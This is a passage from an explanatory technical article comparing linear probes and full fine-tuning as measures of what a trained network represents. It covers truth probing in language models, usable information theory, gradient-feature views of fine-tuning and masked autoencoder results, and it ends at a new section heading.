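# Linear Probes and Full Fine-Tuning as Bounds on What a Neural Network Represents

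## What are a linear probe and full fine-tuning?

A linear probe and full fine-tuning are two ways of training a classifier on top of a trained neural network. The probe fits a small linear classifier to the numbers the network computes on the way to its output, without changing the network. Full fine-tuning continues training all the network's weights on the same labels. Researchers compare the two because they differ so much in power. A linear probe can detect a property of the input only if the network already represents it in a very simple form, while fine-tuning can rearrange the network's computation or add new computation to fit the labels. The gap between their scores therefore seems informative about what the network represented before the extra training.

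### Layers, activations and latent variables

A language model is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Given the sentence "The city of Paris is in France," the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, partly by mixing in information from earlier positions. The numbers at any stage are the network's activations, and the vector of activations at a given layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, released in 2024, has 32 layers, and each representation holds 4,096 numbers.

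For whole sentences, researchers usually use the vector over the final token, here the full stop, because it is the only position where the model has processed the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave some evidence for this choice in *The Geometry of Truth*. They recorded activations from a run on a true statement and pasted them, one position and layer at a time, into a run on a false one. In LLaMA-2-13B, replacing the vectors over the end of the statement and its full stop pushed the model towards answering "TRUE", which few other replacements did.

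The sentence about Paris is true, but nothing in the input marks it as true. Truth is a latent variable here, meaning a property of the input or its source that the network is not directly given and may or may not encode. The vector over the full stop might still differ systematically between true and false statements. One reason is that separating them can help the network predict later tokens. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. The model first memorised individual facts and only later came to separate true from false linearly, which lowered its error on the tokens that followed.

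### Fitting a linear probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed for truth with 1,594 statements of the Paris kind, half of them true. They trained on 1,116 and held back 478 for the test. The procedure begins by running every statement through the network and storing the vector *h* from each layer together with the statement's label. The network stays frozen, meaning that no later step changes its weights. The next step fits a classifier of the form

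softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

where *W* is a matrix with one row per possible answer and one column per activation, *b* is a list with one number per answer, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts *W* and *b*, and nothing else, so as to raise the probability of the correct labels.

With only two answers, the probe needs just a single direction in the 4,096-dimensional space. It projects *h* onto that direction and classifies the statement as true if the projection passes a threshold. Poulis and colleagues first subtract the average vector and drop *b*, which leaves one vector of 4,096 weights that they call the truth direction. The fitting problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in an inferior local solution.

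A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of 1,116 points, even a random one, so its score on the training statements is close to worthless. Researchers limit this overfitting by penalising large weights or by reducing the vectors' dimensions beforehand. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, compress each vector to 16 dimensions before fitting the probe. Even with these limits, the probe must be judged by its score on held-out inputs.

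Using a linear probe also requires choosing a layer. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that probe accuracy for truth tends to peak in the middle of the network across several models and datasets, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result of 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. The best test score among 32 layers is partly luck, and choosing the layer on separate validation data avoids this problem. Mehri and Schütze do this ten times. Each time, they set aside a tenth of the training examples, select the layer using only the other nine tenths, refit the probe at that layer, and predict the tenth they set aside.

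A probe's score depends on more than the network being probed. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2022) formally describes it as a function of the original model, that model's training data, the probing classifier and the probing dataset. Calling a variable "extractable" therefore means that a stated kind of predictor, trained on a stated amount of labelled data, can predict it on held-out inputs.

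### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can start from the same labelled statements and a copy of the same pretrained weights. The researcher adds a new output layer, typically softmax(*Wh* + *b*) again, where *h* is now the last layer's vector. Training a probe would update only this new layer, but full fine-tuning updates the weights in every layer. For each batch of statements, backpropagation computes how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and the training algorithm then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that should reduce it. After several passes through the data, the researcher scores the network on held-out statements, having used validation data to choose settings such as the learning rate (the size of the steps).

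Some studies train the model to write the answer as its next token instead of adding a new output layer. Mehri and Schütze did this with eleven language models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. They retrained all the weights for 20 passes over the training examples, by which point every model answered all of them correctly, and then tested the models on subjects left out of training.

Either way, the vector *h* after fine-tuning is no longer the one given to the probe, so the fine-tuning score describes a modified network rather than the original one measured by the probe.

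Some methods fall between a linear probe and full fine-tuning. Partial fine-tuning retrains only the last few layers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced, freezes each pretrained weight matrix *W*₀ and trains two thin matrices *B* and *A* beside it, so that the layer computes *W*₀*h* + *BAh* from its input *h*. If *W*₀ is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* at rank 16 contain 131,072 in total.

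The counts below are based on OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists it with 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 7.30 billion parameters. OLMo-2-7B's successor has the same number of layers and vector size, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

| Procedure (two possible answers) | What training adjusts | Trainable numbers |
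|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | *W* and *b* | 8,194 |
| LoRA, rank 16, on every weight matrix in the layers | *B* and *A* for each matrix, plus the output layer | about 40 million |
| Partial fine-tuning of the last two layers | all weights in those layers, plus the output layer | about 405 million |
| Full fine-tuning | every weight, plus the output layer | about 7.3 billion |

Full fine-tuning adjusts roughly 890,000 times as many numbers as the probe. Its training problem is also not convex, so the outcome depends on the learning rate and the random seed, and the score partly reflects how carefully someone tuned the training. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models to label prompts as safe or unsafe. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points. When they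 chose both learning rates by the same search on one of their two architectures, the gap closed.

### Reading the scores

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is the most familiar score, but it means little without the chance level. Guessing is right 50% of the time when true and false statements are equally common, and 10% of the time when there are ten equally common answers. If nine statements in ten are true, a classifier that always answers "true" is 90% accurate without using the vector. Mehri and Schütze correct for this imbalance by computing accuracy separately for each answer and averaging the results, which makes the chance level one over the number of answers. Truth-probing studies often report AUROC instead, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and scoring every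 true statement above every false one gives 1.

Neither kind of score reflects how confident the classifier was, but cross-entropy, the quantity that training minimises, does. For one statement it equals −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The loss is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5, about 0.15 bits when *p* is 0.9, and about 3.3 bits when the classifier is confidently wrong and *p* is 0.1. A balanced true-or-false label carries 1 bit of uncertainty, so a probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits on held-out statements has removed 0.7 bits of it. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) uses this subtraction to estimate information from a probe's loss. Such a reduction can be called "usable information" if one states which class of predictors achieved it.

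An in-distribution test draws held-out inputs from the same source as the training set, such as new cities in the same template. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs of a different kind. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new plain statements. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored an AUROC of about 0, far worse than guessing, because they ranked false statements above true ones almost without exception. Marks and Tegmark had suggested a feature that would behave this way, which is how closely the words in a statement are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, which is evidence of truth in a plain sentence but of falsehood in a negated one. Probes trained the same way on the middle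 layers handled negation well.

Text can also be out of distribution relative to the network's own training text. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to statements, changed their word order or translated them into French and Spanish, then trained new probes on the altered versions. Probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original statements of a simple true/false dataset. Scores fell as the wording grew less like ordinary text. The probes had trained on the altered wording too, so the drop cannot be due to their failing to transfer from the original wording.

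The same problem occurs with fine-tuned models. Alderete and colleagues' safety classifiers outscored a much larger prompted model on data like their training set. But they flagged 27–66% of harmless but alarming-looking prompts as unsafe, while the larger model flagged 2–3%. An in-distribution score, whether from a probe or a fine-tuned model, shows that the classifier learned something that correlates with the label in that dataset, which may not be the variable of interest.

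### What the probe was for

The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Belinkov traces the idea to work in 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio worked with image classifiers, and their purpose was closer to engineering than to questions about knowledge. They compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without disturbing it. In one diagnostic use, they built a deliberately over-deep network of 128 layers with a shortcut around the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that the bypassed half was doing nothing.

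In ResNet-50, a standard network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probes' error rate was 0.99 on the raw pixels and fell almost steadily with depth, to 0.31 near the output. No layer can contain more information about the photograph than the one before it, because a layer can only transform what it receives. Whether there is a lion in the picture, for example, is at most one bit of information, and that bit is already in the pixels. Alain and Bengio explained that the error falls because the network gradually transforms the information into a form from which a linear classifier can identify the category.

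Pixels are a clear example of data containing a variable that a linear probe can't read. Suppose a linear probe for truth in a language model scores near chance at every layer, but full fine-tuning on the same statements scores 95%. A natural interpretation, by analogy with pixels, is that the network encoded truth all along, but nonlinearly. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a nonlinear encoding of truth. Choi and colleagues found that retraining the layers of a speech model above a given point recovered more information about words than a linear probe did at that point, and concluded that the model's later layers retain this information nonlinearly.

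However, they retrained only the layers after the one under study, so the representation stayed fixed and anything the retrained layers recovered had to be in it. Full fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, and seven billion adjustable weights may be enough to learn from the labels something that the network did not encode before. A low probe score with a high fine-tuning score is therefore as consistent with the information being learned during fine-tuning as with it being "present but not linear", so the popular second reading is a hypothesis that needs testing.

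## In what sense is either score an upper bound?

Neither score is strictly a maximum, though researchers often treat a linear probe's score as the most that anyone could read linearly from a representation, and a fine-tuning score as the most that anyone could extract from the network at all. Suppose a probe trained on 1,116 statements labels 90% of new ones correctly. Another direction in the same 4,096-dimensional space might reach 94%, and training may have missed it because those particular statements favoured a slightly different direction. We therefore know that a linear classifier can do about as well as 90%, but not whether another one could do better.

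### The best reader and the trained reader

A reader here is any function that turns a representation, or the input itself, into probabilities for the possible answers. Linear probes on layer 12 form one class of readers, with one member for every setting of *W* and *b*. The best score that any reader in this class can achieve over the whole distribution of inputs is an upper bound, but only for this class, layer and distribution. Training picks out one member of the class, so the trained probe's score over the whole distribution is a lower bound on that best score. Its score on a finite test set can be higher or lower than its score over the whole distribution by chance. With 478 statements and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points.

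Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built a measure of information on this idea of a best reader. Let Z be the latent variable, H the representation and V the class of readers. The measure starts from the lowest average log loss that readers in V can achieve:

H_V(Z|H) = inf over *f* in V of E[−log₂ *f*[*h*](*z*)]

Here *f*[*h*](*z*) is the probability that reader *f* gives to the answer *z* after seeing the vector *h*, and E is an average over the whole distribution rather than a sample. The infimum, "inf", is the lowest value that the readers reach or come arbitrarily close to. (By convention, H followed by brackets stands for entropy, or uncertainty, while H alone is the representation.) H_V(Z) is the same quantity for readers that see no representation and can learn only how common each answer is. Usable information is the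 difference between the two:

I_V(H→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|H)

The definition requires V to include readers that ignore their input, which a linear probe can do by setting *W* to zero. This ensures that usable information is never negative. The earlier probe removed 0.7 bits of uncertainty, so it indicates at least 0.7 bits of linearly usable information, sampling error aside.

Adding readers to V never raises the best loss. So if one class contains another and both can match the overall frequencies of the answers, usable information is at least as high for the larger class. If V contains every possible function, I_V equals Shannon's mutual information, I(Z;H), which is the reduction in uncertainty available to a reader with unlimited computing power.

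Fitting minimises a probe's loss on one sample, so its minimum training loss is on average below the true value, H_V(Z|H), while its expected loss on new inputs is above it. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on how far the training-sample estimate of usable information can be from the true value. The limit has one term for the class's capacity to fit random patterns and another that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The truth probe can fit almost any labelling of its training statements, so the gap between its two losses is very wide. Mehri and Schütze's compression to 16 dimensions narrows the gap but also shrinks the class, so the score then estimates the performance of the best probe on 16 numbers rather than on 4,096.

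The same definition covers full fine-tuning. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) took V to be everything that a given architecture can compute when no weight is frozen. They estimated usable information by fine-tuning one copy of a model on the real inputs and another on empty strings, then subtracting the first copy's held-out loss from the second's. They did this with four small language models on a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. After about three passes through the training data, the estimates began to fall, and by the tenth pass they were at their lowest for all four models, although accuracy had slipped only slightly. The best possible score within each class stayed the same throughout. The estimates fell because the models overfitted, which affected log loss well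 before accuracy.

### Why not always use the strongest reader?

A larger class of readers never has a worse best reader, and in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that nobody should settle for a linear one. A reader's expected loss is never below H(Z|H), the uncertainty about Z that would remain for someone who knew the representation and could compute without limit. The loss exceeds H(Z|H) by the average divergence between the reader's probabilities and the correct ones. H(Z) minus the loss is therefore a lower bound on I(Z;H), and better readers give tighter bounds. Pimentel and colleagues saw no problem in a powerful probe that "learns the task", because a reader can learn to predict Z from H only if H contains information about Z.

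They then combined this with a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality:

I(Z;H) ≤ I(Z;X)

The network computes H from the input sentence X alone, so anyone who has X could compute H and make any prediction that H allows. H therefore can't contain more information about Z, in Shannon's sense, than X does. If different inputs always give different representations, H also determines X, and the two contain exactly the same amount of information about Z.

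Pimentel and colleagues assumed this uniqueness for BERT, a language model from 2018. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved it for decoder-only transformers, the family that includes GPT-2 and Llama. Their proof treats the distance between two prompts' final-token vectors as a smooth function of the weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of landing in. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different vectors. It then shows that gradient descent almost surely never moves the weights into the zero-probability set. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same vector. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens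 without an error from the vectors at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small, by trying candidate tokens at each position until the vector matched.

The theorem applies to random weights as well as trained ones. In an untrained transformer, the vector over the final full stop identifies the whole sentence. If the sentence alone determines whether it is true, as "The city of Paris is in France" does, then that vector contains all the information about whether it is true. Shannon information therefore cannot distinguish a network that encodes truth from one that does not. Pimentel and colleagues similarly concluded that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the representation.

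Some latent variables remain uncertain even given the full text. For example, it may be impossible to tell from a hotel review whether someone paid its author. I(Z;X) is then smaller than H(Z), and it limits linear probes, larger probes and fine-tuned models equally. It is the only upper bound shared by the two methods that can be stated without specifying a class of readers.

The usual reply to the data-processing argument is that researchers never doubted the information was somewhere in the vector, and want to know how easily a reader can extract it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes this distinction for the text itself. The problem it poses has a single correct answer, and the difficulty is in computing that answer efficiently. Pimentel and colleagues accepted the point and recommended that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously.

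Pimentel and colleagues trained multilayer probes to predict a word's part of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's vectors or fastText's, which give each word a single vector regardless of context. If a BERT vector identifies the sentence and the word's position in it, it also identifies the word, so the best possible probe on BERT's vectors must do at least as well as the best possible probe on fastText's. Yet the BERT probes did better in only five languages. In Turkish, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and the fastText probe left 0.23, although each had been chosen from 50 candidates. Pimentel and colleagues attributed such reversals to the finite training data.

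Usable information is one way to define ease of extraction precisely. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with encrypted messages. Encryption with a publicly known key preserves the Shannon information about the sender's plans, since unlimited computation could undo the encryption, but it reduces the usable information to nearly zero for any reader with realistic computing power. Decryption restores the usable information, much as the layers of an image classifier make the information in pixels readable to a linear probe.

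Xu and colleagues describe this gain as a violation of the data-processing inequality, whereas *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The two descriptions are compatible, because the inequality is a theorem about Shannon information and no similar theorem holds for usable information.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) limits the amount of labelled data instead of the class of functions, and its measure also isn't bound by the data-processing inequality. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) limits the observer's computation, and separates the part of the data that looks random to such an observer from the structure that a model can store in its weights. Both the class of functions and the amount of data matter when comparing probes with fine-tuning, because the two methods differ so much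 in what they can fit with the same labels.

### A worked example

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂, each equal to +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. Let the latent variable be their product, *z* = *h*₁*h*₂. The two numbers determine *z* exactly, so the representation carries 1 bit of Shannon information about *z*.

A linear probe computes a score *s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + *b* and converts it into a probability for *z* = +1. Its loss on each input is log₂(1 + e^(−*zs*)), which is low when the margin *zs* is large and positive. The average margin over the four inputs is

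*w*₁E[*zh*₁] + *w*₂E[*zh*₂] + *b*E[*z*] = *w*₁E[*h*₂] + *w*₂E[*h*₁] + *b*E[*z*] = 0

because *h*₁² and *h*₂² are always 1, and *h*₁, *h*₂ and *z* all average zero. The loss is a convex function of the margin, so its average is at least the loss at the average margin, which is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Setting all the weights to zero achieves exactly 1 bit. The best linear reader therefore does no better than one that ignores the representation, and linear usable information is 0 bits.

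A linear threshold can nevertheless classify three of the four inputs correctly. One such rule answers +1 when *s* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1 is positive and −1 otherwise:

| *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *z* | *s* | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −3 | −1 | no |

No linear threshold can exceed 75% accuracy, because margins that average zero cannot all be positive. The rule in the table makes only one mistake, but it gives that wrong answer a high probability, so its average loss as a probe is 1.44 bits, which is worse than guessing. Training with log loss would shrink the weights towards zero and leave a probe that gives every input a probability of about one half. So "the best linear reader" depends on the score as well as the class. The bound here is 75% for accuracy and 0 bits for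 usable information.

If we add a third number, *h*₃ = *h*₁*h*₂, to the representation, a linear probe can classify every input correctly by putting all its weight on *h*₃. With a weight of 5, its loss is about 0.01 bits, and larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Linear usable information has risen from 0 bits to 1, although *h*₃ adds no information to what was already in *h*₁ and *h*₂.

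If the pretrained network already computes the product *h*₃ = *h*₁*h*₂, a linear probe will find it. If not, a probe with one hidden layer can compute it, since *h*₁*h*₂ = |*h*₁ + *h*₂| − 1 for these inputs and two standard hidden units are enough for an absolute value. Full fine-tuning can also change the network's weights so that the network computes the product itself. All three methods reach 100% accuracy, but only the linear probe's success shows that the pretrained network had computed the product.

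### Where pretraining enters

For a linear probe, the pretrained weights determine each input's vector. Different pretraining would produce different vectors, which would change the set of functions the probe can compute from the inputs. The best linear score therefore depends on both the pretrained representation and the distribution of inputs and labels.

Full fine-tuning has no such dependence, because its class contains every function that the architecture can compute with any setting of its weights. This class is the same whether training starts from pretrained or random weights, so a pretrained OLMo-2-7B and a copy with random weights have the same best possible fine-tuning score. As a pure class bound, this score depends only on the architecture, the input and the label, not on anything that the network learned in pretraining.

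The bound is probably also close to trivial. Some setting of the network's 7.3 billion weights presumably labels almost any ordinary set of true and false statements correctly, which puts the best loss near the Shannon limit. The existence of such a setting therefore doesn't show that a pretrained network "represents truth".

The methods between a probe and full fine-tuning all keep some tie to pretraining:

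| Class of readers | What stays fixed | Does the best score depend on the pretrained weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | the whole network | yes |
| LoRA, rank 16 | each matrix *W*₀, apart from a rank-16 change | yes |
| Partial fine-tuning | the earlier layers | yes, through those layers |
| Full fine-tuning | only the architecture | no |

In practice, pretraining has a large effect on fine-tuning scores because training is limited. The researcher has perhaps a thousand labels and makes a few passes through them, so the starting weights determine which of the many functions that fit those labels gradient descent will reach. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig et al., 2022) starts from the puzzle that fine-tuning a model with 100 million or more parameters on a couple of dozen examples often generalises well, when one might expect severe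 overfitting. The size of the function class cannot explain this, since training from random weights (the from-scratch baseline, discussed later) searches the same class. A measured fine-tuning score is therefore evidence about pretraining, but only because it results from a limited search that starts at the pretrained weights. With unlimited data and a perfect search, the score would no longer depend on those weights.

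### Fine-tuning as a probe on gradients

When fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, one can say more exactly what it inherits from pretraining. Let *f*(θ; *x*) be the score that a network with weights θ gives to the answer "true" for input *x*. Let θ₀ be the weights before fine-tuning, including those of the output layer, and Δ the change that fine-tuning makes. For small Δ, calculus gives the first-order approximation

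*f*(θ₀ + Δ; *x*) ≈ *f*(θ₀; *x*) + ∇*f*(θ₀; *x*)·Δ

The gradient ∇*f*(θ₀; *x*) lists, for each weight, how fast the score for this input would change if that weight changed. Since θ₀ is fixed, each input has one fixed list, just as it has one fixed vector of activations. Fine-tuning sets Δ, and the right-hand side multiplies each number in the list by the matching entry of Δ and adds the products to the original output. The right-hand side is therefore a linear probe on gradient features, with the original output as its starting value. For OLMo-2-7B, the probe would have about 7.3 billion features instead of 4,096.

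The last layer's activations are among these features, because the output layer computes *w*·*h*, and the derivative of *w*·*h* with respect to *w*ᵢ is *h*ᵢ. An ordinary last-layer probe corresponds to a Δ that changes only the output weights. Small-step fine-tuning adds the other gradient features.

Mu, Liang and Li (2020), in *Gradients as Features for Deep Representation Learning*, tested how much gradient features add to a linear classifier. They used a small image network, pretrained without labels, to classify photographs into ten categories. A linear classifier on the network's activations was 62.9% accurate. Adding gradient features from the last convolutional layer raised this to 70.5%, close to the 71.8% they got by fine-tuning that layer. When they computed these thousands of extra features with random weights instead of pretrained ones, accuracy was 62.8%, no better than with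 activations alone.

With so many features, infinitely many choices of Δ fit the training labels. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) models fine-tuning as a linear classifier on gradient features and probing as one on activations. In both cases it studies the weights with the smallest norm that fit the labels, which is the solution gradient descent tends towards when started from zero. A variable that strongly affects the gradient features needs only a small Δ, so training finds it easily. Pretraining shapes the gradient features, so it makes some variables much easier to learn than others.

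A variable can be easy to learn in this way without being anywhere in the network's activations. Take *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the worked example and feed them to a unit that computes

*a* = (*u*₁*h*₁ + *u*₂*h*₂)²

with pretrained weights *u*₁ = 1 and *u*₂ = 0. The unit's output is then *h*₁², which is 1 for every input. A linear probe gets no usable information about *z* from *a*, and none from *h*₁ and *h*₂. But the derivative of *a* with respect to *u*₂ is 2*h*₁*h*₂, or 2*z*. If fine-tuning moves *u*₂ from 0 to 0.01, the output becomes 1.0001 + 0.02*z*, and a threshold at 1.0001 classifies every input correctly. An even smaller change would also work. The pretrained network never computed the product, yet an arbitrarily small adjustment was enough to produce it. A small change in the weights is therefore weak evidence that a variable was already represented.

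*Head2Toe* (Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2022) relates gradient features to activations. In a fully connected network, the derivative of the output with respect to a weight is the activation entering that weight multiplied by the output's sensitivity to the unit the weight feeds. Small-step fine-tuning therefore amounts to a weighted sum of activations from all the layers, with coefficients that can vary from one input to the next. If the coefficients hardly vary, an ordinary linear probe on all the layers together can imitate fine-tuning. In the squared unit, they vary widely. The coefficient on *h*₂ is proportional to *h*₁ and changes sign with it, so the sum contains the product *h*₁*h*₂.

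Evci and colleagues kept a pretrained network's weights fixed and trained a linear classifier on activations selected from every layer. Across 19 image classification tasks with 1,000 training examples each, the classifier matched full fine-tuning on average, with 0.6% of the training computation. Its gains over a last-layer probe were largest on tasks unlike the pretraining task. Much of fine-tuning's apparent advantage over a last-layer probe on these images seems to have come from information that earlier layers held in linear form and later layers had discarded or obscured.

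How well the approximation applies to language models depends on how they are trained. Malladi and colleagues require the output to change almost linearly at each step and the gradient features to stay nearly the same throughout training. In their experiments on 14 language tasks, fine-tuning often met these conditions, though not on every task, when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word, which resembles pretraining. Linear classifiers on gradient features performed much worse when the model used a new output layer instead of a prompt.

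In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) kept fine-tuning close to the linear approximation by penalising distance from the pretrained weights. They proved bounds on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation, then trained a 125-million-parameter model with LoRA to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With a fairly strong penalty, the weights moved a distance of 0.34 and accuracy was 91.2%. Without a penalty, they moved 2.52 and accuracy was 91.6%. The unpenalised model's predictions also differed more from those of its linear approximation. Since a small adjustment and a much larger one can produce almost the same score, you cannot tell from accuracy alone which occurred.

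### When one class contains the other

The best possible score from full fine-tuning is at least as high as the best possible score from a linear probe if both methods read out at the same point. Full fine-tuning with an output layer on the last layer's vector can leave every other weight unchanged, which is the same as training a last-layer linear probe, so it can produce any classifier that the probe can.

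A probe on layer 12 of a 32-layer network is different, because a fine-tuned model still has to carry its information through the twenty layers above. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so setting the output weights of those twenty layers to zero would pass layer 12's vector to the top unchanged. Most models then rescale the vector before the output layer. Rescaling by a positive factor preserves the sign of a projection, so a two-way probe without the constant *b* gives the same answers. But it changes the probabilities, and it can change the answers of a probe that uses a constant. The classes are therefore nearly nested, but not exactly. A probe that combines several layers, or reads a different token position, is not guaranteed to belong to the fine-tuning class.

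Even when a fine-tuned model can represent every function that a linear probe can, the only guarantee is that its best possible score is at least as high as the probe's best possible score. A fine-tuned model can still score below a probe if it overfits, stops at a poor solution or distorts useful features during training.

Choi and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, since they retrained only the layers above the probed one, so both readers received the same vectors. They used XLS-R, a speech model with 300 million parameters and 24 layers. The data were short recordings in six languages, and the readers were trained to identify which of 76 words or 99 phonemes (basic speech sounds) each recording contained. They used log loss on separate validation recordings to decide when to stop training.

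For both readers, they interpret H(Z) minus the loss as a lower bound on the Shannon information between the label and that layer's representation. They call linear probing and fine-tuning theoretically equivalent in the sense that both numbers bound this same quantity. If we interpret the numbers as usable information instead, they estimate different quantities, one for linear readers and one for readers built from the remaining layers. Both interpretations are legitimate, but only the second distinguishes information that is linearly available from information that needs further computation.

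The fine-tuning estimate was higher than the linear probe's for both phonemes and words. Choi and colleagues also tried a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on the word task at five layers, and its estimates fell between the other two. For words, the linear estimate rose towards the middle of the network and then declined. Shannon information cannot rise with depth, so the initial rise must come from the information becoming easier to extract linearly. The hump shrank when they dropped words with few examples, and it did not appear for phonemes. The fine-tuning estimate fell steeply near the top, where hardly any layers remained to retrain and the two classes of probe became almost the same.

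In the early layers on the word task, fine-tuning had the higher information estimate but was slightly less accurate than the linear probe. Choi and colleagues prove that accuracy constrains the information estimate only loosely. With two equally common answers, for example, an accuracy of 75% guarantees only that the estimate is below 0.75 bits. The threshold rule for *h*₁*h*₂ is 75% accurate, and its estimate is −0.44 bits.

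## What can a linear probe miss?

A linear probe can score low on a variable even when the activations contain it and the network uses it. The best-known evidence comes from image recognition, where *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested one pretrained network with a linear probe, full fine-tuning and several methods in between.

### Masked autoencoders

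A masked autoencoder learns from photographs without using labels. Kaiming He and colleagues cut each photograph into 196 patches, hid a random 75% of them and passed the other 49 to an encoder, ViT-Large, which is a transformer with 24 layers, or blocks, and vectors of 1,024 numbers. A smaller network, the decoder, predicted the pixels of the hidden patches from the encoder's output. After training both networks for 800 passes through ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, they discarded the decoder and measured how accurately photographs could be classified using the encoder, compared with 0.1% accuracy from guessing.

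| What training on the labels adjusts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Output layer only (linear probe) | 73.5% |
| Output layer and half of the last block | 79.1% |
| Output layer and the whole last block | 81.0% |
| Every weight, starting from the pretrained ones (full fine-tuning) | 84.9% |
| Every weight, starting from random ones (from-scratch baseline) | 82.5% |

Each block has an attention part, which mixes information between patches, and a feedforward part, which processes each patch's vector separately. Retraining only the feedforward part of the last block (second row of the table) closes about half of the 11.4-point gap between the linear probe and full fine-tuning, and retraining the whole block closes two thirds. Retraining four or six blocks brings accuracy close to that of full fine-tuning.

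These intermediate readers are more informative than full fine-tuning because the vectors they read stay fixed, as in Choi and colleagues' speech experiments. Kaiming He and colleagues concluded that linear probing misses strong but nonlinear features.

However, the last block has about 12.6 million weights, compared with about 1 million for the probe, and was trained on over a million labelled photographs. It may have learned to compute the category from shapes and textures that the frozen blocks represented, just as a probe with a hidden layer can compute the product *h*₁*h*₂ when the network has not. Partial fine-tuning therefore shows that one block can learn to compute the category from the frozen vectors, but not that the pretrained network had already computed it.

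### A probe on the wrong layer

Some of what the probe missed depended on the decoder, which plays no part in the test. He and colleagues repeated the pretraining with decoders of different depths:

| Blocks in the decoder | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5% | 84.8% |
| 2 | 70.0% | 84.9% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 84.9% |
| 8 | 73.5% | 84.9% |
| 12 | 73.3% | 84.4% |

They argue that reconstructing pixels and recognising objects require different features, and that some layers have to specialise in reconstruction. If the decoder has only one block, the encoder's last layers do much of the reconstruction, which makes their output less useful for recognition. A deeper decoder does this part of the reconstruction instead. Fine-tuning can adapt the encoder's last layers to recognition in either case, so the fine-tuning score barely changes with decoder depth.

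Another design choice affected probing and fine-tuning even more unequally. When He and colleagues also fed the encoder placeholders for the hidden patches, the probe's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 59.6%, while accuracy after fine-tuning fell by only 0.7 points.

The probe read only the final output, so the eight-point range in probe scores doesn't show that some of these encoders had learned much less about objects than others. A probe on an earlier layer might have scored higher. Evci and colleagues' finding that a linear classifier on all layers can match full fine-tuning is consistent with this. A low last-layer score may mean only that the variable is linear in another layer.

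### Rankings that reverse

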